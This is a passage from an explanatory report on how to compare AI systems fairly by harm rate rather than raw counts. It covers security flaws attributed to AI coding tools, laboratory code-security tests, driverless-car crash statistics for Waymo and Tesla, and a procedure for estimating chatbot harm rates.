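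Copilot's lead is even larger in pull requests. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found 675 security-related pull requests by coding agents in the AIDev collection as of August 2025. Copilot opened 282 of them, Devin 164, Codex 142, Cursor 54 and Claude Code 33. The data predate most of Claude Code's growth, and a developer can commit Claude Code's work without opening a pull request.

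| Measure | Claude | Copilot | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits, June 2025 to August 2026 | 141,034 | 27,179 | Unsigned work; Copilot's use in editors |
| Signed commits, January 2024 to March 2026 | 138,249 | 118,012 | Unsigned work; most programming languages |
| Repositories with such commits | 2,434 | 4,487 | How heavily each project uses the tool |
| Security-related pull requests to August 2025 | 33 | 282 | Work committed directly; other kinds of task |

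Commits also vary in size, and whether Claude Code's are larger than Copilot's depends on which average you use. In *Agent or Human?*, the median commit changed 60 lines for Claude Code and 26 for Copilot's agent. The means are much higher, at about 635 lines for Claude Code and 796 for Copilot, because a few enormous commits dominate the totals.

User and token counts would have other problems. A vendor can count everyone with an account, everyone active in the past month, or only paying customers, and someone who accepts one suggestion a week counts as much as someone who runs agents all day. Tokens reflect heavy use better, but an agent may read a million tokens of code and test results before changing a line. Neither count measures how much code ended up in public projects, where the Vibe Security Radar could find flaws in it.

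### Dividing by signed commits

For the radar, the most useful measure of exposure is the number of signed commits, because dividing by it can remove the advantage of tools that don't sign. For one tool, let:

- N be the number of commits made with it
- s be the share of those commits that carry its signature
- r be the share that introduce a vulnerability
- c be the chance that the radar finds a vulnerability from a signed commit

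If flawed commits carry a signature as often as other commits do, then:

signed vulnerabilities found = N × s × r × c

signed commits = N × s

signed vulnerabilities per signed commit = r × c

Dividing a tool's attributed vulnerabilities by its signed commits cancels the signing rate, s. Suppose the two tools in the earlier example, which each introduced 100 vulnerabilities, had each made 10,000 commits. The tool that signs 95% of its commits would have 95 attributed vulnerabilities from 9,500 signed commits, and the tool that signs 10% would have 10 from 1,000. Both tools would have the correct rate of 1%, although their counts differ almost tenfold.

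This calculation fails if signing is related to risk. Suppose a third tool also has 100 flawed commits among 10,000 and signs half of its commits, but careful teams keep the signature more often than careless ones. Perhaps only 20 of the flawed commits carry it. The calculation would then give 20 out of 5,000, or 0.4%, instead of 1%. In general, the calculated rate is the true rate multiplied by the ratio of the signing rate among flawed commits to the signing rate among all commits (here 20% ÷ 50%). Nobody has measured this ratio for any coding tool.

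The chance of detection, c, doesn't cancel either, so a tool that people use mostly in easily traced languages will still look worse. Both numbers also have to cover the same projects and dates and use the same definition of a signature.

No published count of commits meets that last condition for the radar, and the choice of count changes which system has the worse rate. The radar reports totals of 49 for Claude Code and 15 for Copilot, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. Dividing these totals by the commit counts in *Agent or Human?* changes the ratio to about 0.6 to 1, so Copilot would have the worse rate, while dividing by Liu and colleagues' counts changes it to 2.8 to 1, so Claude Code would.

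The calculation shows only that a choice of denominator that looks reasonable can reverse the ranking. Neither ratio estimates which tool is safer, because the data sources differ. The radar covers advisories about all kinds of open-source projects from May 2025 to March 2026. *Agent or Human?* covers only established repositories, runs five months longer, and counts only the cloud agent as Copilot. Liu and colleagues start earlier, cover only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and combine Claude Code with anything else that signs as Claude.

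### The same tool in a different language

Even in a perfect count of commits, a commit to a web server would count the same as one to a drawing program. Tools differ in their case mix, meaning who uses them, for what tasks and in what settings, and some uses are much riskier than others.

Programming language is the easiest part of the case mix to measure. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They ran CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of weakness, on about 7,700 of these files. The share with at least one weakness was:

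| Language | ChatGPT | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| JavaScript | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| TypeScript | 2.5% | 7.1% |

The rate of weaknesses varied more by programming language than by tool. CodeQL checks for fewer types of weakness in Python (123) than in JavaScript or TypeScript (170 each), so Python's higher rate isn't simply due to more checks. The 7.1% rate for Copilot's TypeScript is very uncertain because it is based on only 2 files with weaknesses out of 28. CodeQL found syntax errors in the other 41 of the 69 files.

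The tools were also used for different languages. Python made up 40% of the ChatGPT files but 22% of the Copilot files, and another 40% of the Copilot files were in C or C++, which the security analysis left out. Here is what such differences can do to two imaginary tools that are equally safe in each language:

| | Python files | Flawed (18%) | TypeScript files | Flawed (3%) | All flawed files |
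|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 800 | 144 | 200 | 6 | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Tool B | 300 | 54 | 700 | 21 | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) |

Tool A's overall incident rate is twice tool B's only because people use A for more Python work. Switching a Python project from A to B would not make incidents less likely.

Case mix can also make a tool look flawless. Schreiber and Tippe found no weaknesses in code from Amazon CodeWhisperer, but they had only 30 files to check, 28 in TypeScript and 2 in JavaScript. If those files had weaknesses at the same rates as ChatGPT's files in those languages, we would expect fewer than one file with a weakness, and the chance of finding none would be about 41%.

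### Projects, users and reviewers

The same line of code can be harmless in one project and dangerous in another. Liu and colleagues describe a commit in which Copilot added a shell command. An attacker can't exploit that by itself, but could if the program later put user input into the command. A tool used mostly for internet-facing services will therefore produce more exploitable flaws than one used for private scripts, even if both write the same code. Services with many users also attract more security researchers, who are more likely to publish what they find.

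User skill could matter in either direction. Schreiber and Tippe cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it, and one by Sandoval and colleagues in which people with AI help did better. A tool popular with beginners may get worse prompts and less checking than one popular with professionals. Schreiber and Tippe also suspect that their sample has too many beginners, because students may be more likely to write a comment crediting ChatGPT.

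Reviewers then decide which code reaches users. Rabbi and colleagues scanned the 675 security-related pull requests with Semgrep, another program that flags risky patterns, and found new problems in 104. Their figures for each agent and outcome give these totals:

| Agent | Pull requests | With a new problem | Merged | Merged with a new problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 282 | 43 (15%) | 110 | 13 |
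| Devin | 164 | 28 (17%) | 74 | 15 |
| Codex | 142 | 16 (11%) | 121 | 15 |
| Cursor | 54 | 11 (20%) | 27 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 33 | 6 (18%) | 22 | 5 |

Codex had the lowest share of pull requests with a problem, but projects merged 85% of its pull requests and only 39% of Copilot's. As a result, 10.6% of all Codex's pull requests were merged with a problem, compared with 4.6% of Copilot's. The agent that looks safest therefore changes from Codex to Copilot when only merged problems are counted. Claude Code's sample, 6 out of 33, is too small to place it in either ranking, since chance alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 34%.

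Reviewers don't seem to have rejected pull requests with flagged code more often than others. Semgrep found new problems in 14% of the merged pull requests and 13% of the rejected ones. Rabbi and colleagues found that projects often rejected pull requests for other reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests. Some of the flagged patterns were probably harmless, so reviewers may have been right to accept them. But these results give no reason to assume that review removes most of the risk. How readily a project merges pull requests can still greatly affect how many flaws are counted against a tool.

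### New tools look clean

A vulnerability enters the count only when someone finds and publishes it, which may be years after the commit. Suppose two tools each made 100,000 commits and introduced 100 vulnerabilities. One tool's commits are all two years old and the other's are three months old. If people find half of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, they will have found 75 from the older tool and about 16 from the newer one, so the newer tool will seem almost five times as safe.

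Flaws can stay in code for a long time. Liu and colleagues followed 464,900 problems that AI commits had introduced, most of them minor, and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers fix many problems or rewrite the code early, and that the remaining problems can last much longer. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to one project, and it was still there in 2026.

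The delay also hides improvement. If every coding tool stopped introducing vulnerabilities tomorrow, the radar would still find vulnerabilities in code the tools had already written, and the monthly count could keep rising for some time.

How hard people look for vulnerabilities also changes. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that the number published each month, across all software, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which attributes changes in the pace of discovery and the types of vulnerability found partly to AI. If more searching doubled every tool's count, comparisons between tools wouldn't change. But if AI is better at finding some types of flaw than others, tools that tend to produce those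 types will seem to get worse.

### From 6 cases to 35

These effects make the radar's best-known trend, a rise from 6 cases in January 2026 to 35 in March, much less alarming. Two of the effects can be roughly estimated.

If the number of published vulnerabilities grew at a steady pace from January to August, it rose by about 24% between January and March. Use of AI tools was growing too. Liu and colleagues' data include 79,986 commits that were three to six months old and 147,979 that were less than three months old, an increase of 85% in three months, or about 51% in two. If the harm rate stayed the same, the two increases together would raise the count from 6 cases to about 11 (6 × 1.24 × 1.51).

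The radar found three times that many. The unexplained part of the jump could mean that AI-written code was becoming more dangerous, but it could also have other causes. January's 6 may have been low by chance, since a count of 6 is common when 9 are expected. A burst of advisories from OpenClaw, the source of about 20 of the radar's cases, could account for much of the jump. More consistent signing or a change in the model that judges the cases could also have contributed.

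The estimate is rough because published vulnerabilities may have grown faster in some months than in others, and the commits behind March's cases were probably older than those in the comparison. Still, a sixfold rise in the count doesn't mean the harm rate rose anywhere near sixfold.

### Checking every commit in the same way

Researchers can avoid the delay and the uneven searching by checking the code themselves instead of waiting for advisories. Liu and colleagues ran the same checking programs on the code before and after each of 302,579 signed commits and counted the new problems on the lines it changed. Most concerned style or maintenance, and 4.7% concerned security.

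| Tool | Commits with any new problem | New problems per commit | New security problems per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 7.5% | 1.30 | 4.5 |
| Devin | 9.4% | 0.89 | 4.3 |
| Cursor | 10.9% | 1.59 | 9.0 |
| Claude | 11.5% | 1.95 | 10.3 |
| Gemini | 14.8% | 1.39 | 6.2 |

The ranking depends on the measure. Gemini has the highest share of commits with a problem, while Claude has the most problems per commit. Copilot and Devin each rank best on at least one measure.

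The security column is closest to what the radar counts, and there Claude's rate is 2.3 times Copilot's. This is better evidence against Claude than the radar's raw count, because dividing by commits adjusts for the amount of use, and every commit got the same checks regardless of the project's age or fame. Differences in signing rates don't matter either if signing is unrelated to risk.

Commit size could also explain the difference. If Claude's commits in this study were typically 2.3 times as large as Copilot's, as the medians in *Agent or Human?* suggest, the two tools could have about the same number of security problems per line. If the averages are a better guide, Claude's commits were smaller and its rate per line would look even worse. All 22,687 security problems were concentrated in 5,142 commits, so some very large changes could have had a big effect on a tool's average.

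Rates per line can also mislead. Schreiber and Tippe report one weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, and conclude that Copilot was safer. But dividing their total lines by their total weaknesses gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the conclusion. They may have calculated a figure for each file and averaged them, which would give a short file as much influence as a long one.

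The checking programs also don't establish that a problem they flag is a real vulnerability. The most common security warning in Liu and colleagues' data, with 8,677 cases, concerns code that builds a file path from several parts. This is dangerous if an attacker controls one of the parts, as in the report-reading function earlier, but often nobody outside the program does. Two of the researchers checked a sample of problems of all kinds by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

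Finally, the study doesn't adjust for differences in what each tool was used to write. Limiting it to three languages removes some of this variation, but one tool's code may still include more Python or more web servers than another's. Liu and colleagues say that the differences between tools may come from how and where people use them. They argue that switching tools won't solve the problem, since all five introduced the same broad kinds of flaw. Switching wouldn't avoid those kinds of flaw, but a twofold difference in security problems would be a good reason to switch if it persisted on identical work.

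### Giving every model the same work

Laboratory tests can give each model the same work. In a test described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the security company has models complete the same 80 programming tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, without telling them to write secure code. It then checks each answer for one of four flaws: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography. The first three let an attacker insert commands or false entries into a database, a web page or a log.

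In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July 2026, models passed an average of 56% of the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 68%, and more than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%. By the end of October, the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%, according to Veracode (2026).

This design removes most of the problems with the radar's count. Popularity and signatures don't affect the scores, and every model gets the same languages, tasks and prompts. Nobody has to wait for a flaw to become public. Differences between scores therefore reflect the models, apart from chance, which isn't negligible with 80 tasks. If each task counts equally, the gap between 68% and 73% is only four tasks.

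The results also depend heavily on which tasks Veracode chose. In July, models passed 87% of cryptography tests and 83% of SQL injection tests, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. A test with more SQL tasks would have given the same models a much higher average. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that nearly all of the improvement in October came from one type of flaw. That type must have been log injection, because the scores for cryptography and SQL injection barely moved and cross-site scripting rose only to 18%.

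The programming language again makes a large difference. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that models passed 63% of the tests in Python and 30% in Java, a wider gap than the one between July's best model and the typical one. Python did well in these tests but badly in Schreiber and Tippe's study, which compared it with JavaScript and TypeScript and looked for many more kinds of weakness. An analyst therefore can't correct every tool's count with a fixed adjustment for Python.

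Rankings can also change quickly. In October 2025, Veracode scored GPT-5 Mini at 72%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 49%. A year later, Anthropic's best model had caught up with OpenAI's. The radar's entries for Claude Code cover code from many months and several models, so even a perfectly accurate rate based on them would average old versions, some of which scored far worse than the one a developer would use today.

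Veracode sells software for finding and fixing security flaws, so it benefits when AI-written code looks insecure. This is a reason to be cautious about the choice of tasks and the size of the failure rate, but less of a reason to doubt the ranking, because Veracode has no obvious interest in whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first.

The bigger limitation is that these tests measure models rather than coding tools in use. Claude Opus 5.5 may write safer code in a tool that runs security checks and lets it correct its mistakes than in one that accepts its first answer. Developers may also ask for secure code, and reviewers may catch the model's mistakes. Two models that both score 73% in the laboratory could therefore have very different rates of published vulnerabilities.

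## What do car crash statistics show about comparing systems by rate?

Driving is one of the few fields where outsiders can compare an AI system's rate of harm in real use with that of an alternative, because miles driven are a natural measure of exposure and US companies have to report certain crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calculates that up to June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An independent study that used different methods also found a large reduction. For most other companies, only the number of crashes is public, which is little help in judging how safe their cars are.

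### Who has to report a crash

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Driver assistance (officially "Level 2") steers and controls speed while a person supervises. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, sometimes with nobody at the wheel. A crash counts if the technology was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't exclude a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

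NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the current duties:

| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Other property damage | No report | Report monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

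The $1,000 threshold dates from an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, operators of automated systems had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The amendment also ended most cases of different companies reporting the same crash.

These changes make it hard to compare counts from before and after June 2025. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. In exactly half of them, the automated car was standing still and the researchers thought a reasonable person wouldn't have called the police. Companies no longer have to report many such crashes, so the count can fall even if the cars drive no better. The automated car will also seem to have hit something in a larger share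 of crashes, because many of those in which somebody else hit it have dropped out of the data.

### Why counts by carmaker mislead

When NHTSA first released the data, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes and Honda for 90. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer without such data may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch, and may not learn that driver assistance was on. If Tesla had heard of 90% of its reportable crashes and Honda of 30%, the two companies could have had equal numbers of crashes and still shown this three-to-one ratio. These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies can determine the real ones.

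NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about this effect, which resembles the penalty for coding tools that sign their commits. It also notes that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, and that the agency hasn't adjusted the counts for miles or any other measure of exposure.

More recent figures have the same problem. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a post on a blog critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an airbag deployment from January to September 2026. That is about 2.7 times the previous year's total, so the crash rate rose only if people drove less than 2.7 times as far with the technology on. Motorhead argues that crashes did grow faster than miles, but the mileage comes from Tesla's reports on its Full Self-Driving software, while the crash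 count appears to cover all of Tesla's driver assistance.

Tesla advertises that cars using Full Self-Driving have far fewer major collisions than human drivers do. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data. Even a correct rate would measure the software and its supervising driver together, because an attentive driver prevents some crashes that the software would have caused.

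Even counting the crashes of automated systems takes work. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, began with 3,773 filings running to August 2026. Removing repeated reports, crashes off public roads, and cases in which the automation wasn't driving left 2,450 separate crashes.

One field in the data is supposed to show whether a car had a driver, but companies fill it in differently. Waymo enters "None" for a driverless car, while Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, entered "Remote". A search for "None" in 2021–2024 finds 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Anyone who relied on that search would conclude that almost no other company's driverless cars had crashed.

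### From crashes to a rate

Waymo voluntarily publishes the distance its cars have driven without a human driver. By June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes it has reported to NHTSA with police records of crashes involving human drivers.

Waymo's reports include minor collisions that police records often miss, because people seldom call the police about them. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that caused an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment.

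Waymo bases its human benchmark on crashes and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded areas have more crashes per mile. The benchmark varies widely by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

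Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two ordinary cars adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo and an ordinary car adds only one to Waymo's. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure as the benchmark would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

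Waymo also has to allow for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which leaves about 68% in police records. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

The comparison itself is then simple:

Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 = about 182 injury crashes

human benchmark: 3.77 × 271.3 = about 1,023 injury crashes

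rate ratio = 0.67 ÷ 3.77 = 0.18

Waymo's rate is 18% of the human rate, which is a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes.

A count of 182 typically varies by chance by about its square root, 13.5, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction. That gives 155 to 209 crashes, or a reduction of 80% to 85%. Waymo uses more exact formulas, but the result should be similar. The human rate adds very little random variation because it comes from billions of miles.

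This interval doesn't account for error in the 32% correction, which is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the ratio would be 0.67 ÷ 2.56, or 0.26, and the reduction would still be 74%. Crashes with an airbag deployment provide another check, because Waymo makes no correction for them. Its rate for those crashes is 0.29 per million miles against a benchmark of 1.61, also 82% lower.

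Waymo doesn't adjust its own injury count. It reasons that its sensors detect crashes and that the Standing General Order requires it to report every alleged injury. Since June 2025, this may slightly overstate what companies must report. As NHTSA describes the current rules, a company might not have to report a minor injury if another driver hit its car, nobody went to hospital and the damage was below $1,000. If the true count were 50% higher than 182, the reduction would be 73%.

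The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. Scanlon and colleagues developed the human benchmarks in 2024, and Kusano and colleagues applied them to 7.1 million miles that year and 56.7 million in 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the first comparison showed 80% fewer injury crashes. The figure has barely changed since, although Waymo now has 38 times as many miles.

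### Can Waymo's own figures be trusted?

Waymo measures the miles, writes the crash reports and publishes the analysis, so it has many opportunities to bias the results in its favor. Peer review wouldn't necessarily reveal a false mileage figure. But with 182 injury crashes, Waymo would match the human rate only if its cars had driven 48 million miles instead of the reported 271 million. Waymo also lists the NHTSA report number of each crash, so outsiders can check which ones it counted.

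Teoh and colleagues did an independent comparison for IIHS. They handled unreported crashes differently, removing any Waymo crash that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police and leaving the human figures unadjusted. Normally, two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

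IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions, and the wording of such descriptions can influence readers. Jang had a language model classify operators' reports and told it to use only the points of contact to decide which vehicle hit the other. Separate data on the contact area indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Human readers may be less easily influenced, but Jang's result is a good reason to prefer coded facts about damage to an operator's account.

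The IIHS results also vary between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this difference may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The data support this, since injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix, as would be expected if San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on two crashes.

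### Easier roads and a low bar

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Comparing them with human drivers in the same area and excluding freeways addresses part of this objection. However, Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the human traffic data are annual averages, and its results provide little evidence about driving in snow. IIHS found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with only 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may simply spend more time on slow roads, but nobody has the data on mileage by speed limit needed to check this.

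The choice of benchmark affects the result. IIHS's human rate covers whole urban areas and gives no extra weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, or about 2.19 after correcting for unreported crashes. Against the corrected rate, Waymo's 0.67 would be a reduction of 69% instead of 82%. This comparison is rough because it mixes different periods, but Waymo's rate is still well below the human rate.

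Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, since some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver doesn't make a car "safe". A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody records that. Some studies do use narrower comparison groups. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

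### Deaths, empty cars and fault

Waymo's cars still haven't driven enough miles to say much about deaths. IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles it studied, but at the human rate only about 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in three. Over 271.3 million miles, about six would be expected, and only a total of zero or one would be clear evidence of a lower rate. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. It groups deaths with serious injuries and reports a 95% reduction for the combined category.

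Driverless cars can also travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted. Across all operators, Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often somebody gets hurt. The airbag figures help avoid this problem because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside.

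Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was responsible. IIHS judged that Waymo was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. Counting only those would make Waymo look far better, but the comparison would be unfair unless human drivers' crashes were counted the same way. It could also hide a problem, since a car that often brakes for no good reason may cause others to run into it.

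The evidence on that problem is mixed but fairly reassuring. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the interval for that figure just barely includes no difference. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Among human drivers, the two are equally common.

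### What Tesla's robotaxi data leave out

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in the car. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold all its crash descriptions as confidential business information, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In May 2026 it released the 17 withheld descriptions, which cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026.

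Without the descriptions, all 17 crashes would have looked like failures of Tesla's software. In six of them, someone hit a stationary Tesla. In at least five, the software drove the car into an object, such as a metal chain or a wooden pole. In another two, a remote operator had taken over the driving and then hit a fence or a construction barricade, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also reports.

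The descriptions still don't give a crash rate, because Tesla doesn't publish regular mileage by city and by whether a person was supervising. It has given occasional totals. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company cited more than 380,000 such miles. If "notable" means that somebody was hurt, Waymo's human benchmark would predict about 1.4 such crashes over that distance, and ordinary drivers would have none about a quarter of the time. Tesla's record is therefore compatible with driving much better than people or no better.

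*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported in November that Tesla's new Cybercab had been in eight crashes in two months. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated in October that Tesla had 1,000 robotaxis of all kinds, but the size of a fleet doesn't show how far it drives. Eight crashes would be about 27 per million miles if 100 Cybercabs each drove 50 miles a day for 60 days, but fewer than two per million miles if 500 each drove 150 miles a day over the same period.

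Researchers can still compare kinds of crash without mileage data. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 19% and 56% of the human share, depending on the definitions. This comparison can include every operator that reports crashes, but it can't show which one has the highest crash rate, because a company could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo and ten times as many per mile.

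### What made a fair rate possible

For Waymo, researchers had the crashes that the company was legally required to report, the number of miles its cars drove, and police and traffic records for human drivers in the same areas. They could also choose outcomes that appear in both sets of records, such as airbag deployments. Because the crash reports are public, IIHS could make different choices in its analysis and check whether the result held up.

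The mileage is the weakest part of this arrangement because Waymo could stop publishing it at any time. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that without mileage from other companies, it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects, not a program for comparing crash rates.

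## How would a fair harm rate for each system be worked out?

Few AI companies publish usage data comparable to Waymo's mileage, so an analyst usually has to estimate both the number of harms and the amount of use from partial sources. Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for this, designed to show whether one kind of harm is becoming more or less common per use. Most of its steps also help in comparing systems.

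### Asking a question that has a number for an answer

The procedure starts with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for:

- **Subject:** the people, conversations or pieces of work at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period

A question about a coding tool might be "Of the commits that Claude Code helped to write for public web applications, how many introduced a vulnerability rated high or critical in 2026?" The answer would be different if "helped to write" were changed to "signed", so the analyst has to choose one and say which.

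The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately, using the best evidence available for each:

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count from an authoritative source | Compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | An estimate built from several partial sources | User numbers combined with a survey |
| 3 | A range given by experts | A panel's guess at how many scams go unreported |
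| 4 | No estimate | Experts disagree, or their range covers more than a factor of 100 |

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, so the analyst abstains if either is at tier 4. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms. The telecoms company Verizon recorded a fall from 117 breaches to 50 at such firms, but a rise from 927 to 1,300 across the whole financial sector, where the size of most victims was unknown. Nobody had counted the attempted attacks either.

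Otherwise, the analyst compares two periods. If exposure grew, the harm is "escalating" if the harm rate rose and "mitigating" if it fell. If exposure shrank, the harm is "concentrating" if the rate rose and "receding" if it fell. A "mitigating" harm can still hurt more people each year, because exposure may grow faster than the rate falls.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study compares 2024 with 2025 by the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support about them.

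Mengesha and colleagues first used the AI Incident Database to estimate a minimum number of cases. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025, the 12 entries mentioned earlier covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of those entries concerned individual people. Almost the entire increase came from two others that each described many cases.

The minimum therefore rose at least 5,000-fold because somebody submitted two articles of a kind missing from the previous year. It is also unreliable, because OpenAI's figure for users with suicidal thoughts doesn't measure how often ChatGPT replied badly. In addition, the researchers' software is supposed to give no result when either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two.

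They based their main estimate on other data:

1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, kept the roughly 18% who live in the United States, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They applied OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15% for conversations about suicide. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, which is the exposure.
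3. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. The classification is "mitigating".

This conclusion depends almost entirely on step 3. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies, so most errors in the user numbers cancel when they then divide harm by exposure. That leaves OpenAI's assessment of its own models and the assumption that every other chatbot improved equally at the same time. OpenAI also ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the totals in the millions may also be too high.

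The annual totals also don't show when the change happened. On the same assumptions, harmful conversations would have fallen from roughly 600,000 in July 2025 to 130,000 in December, although the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024.

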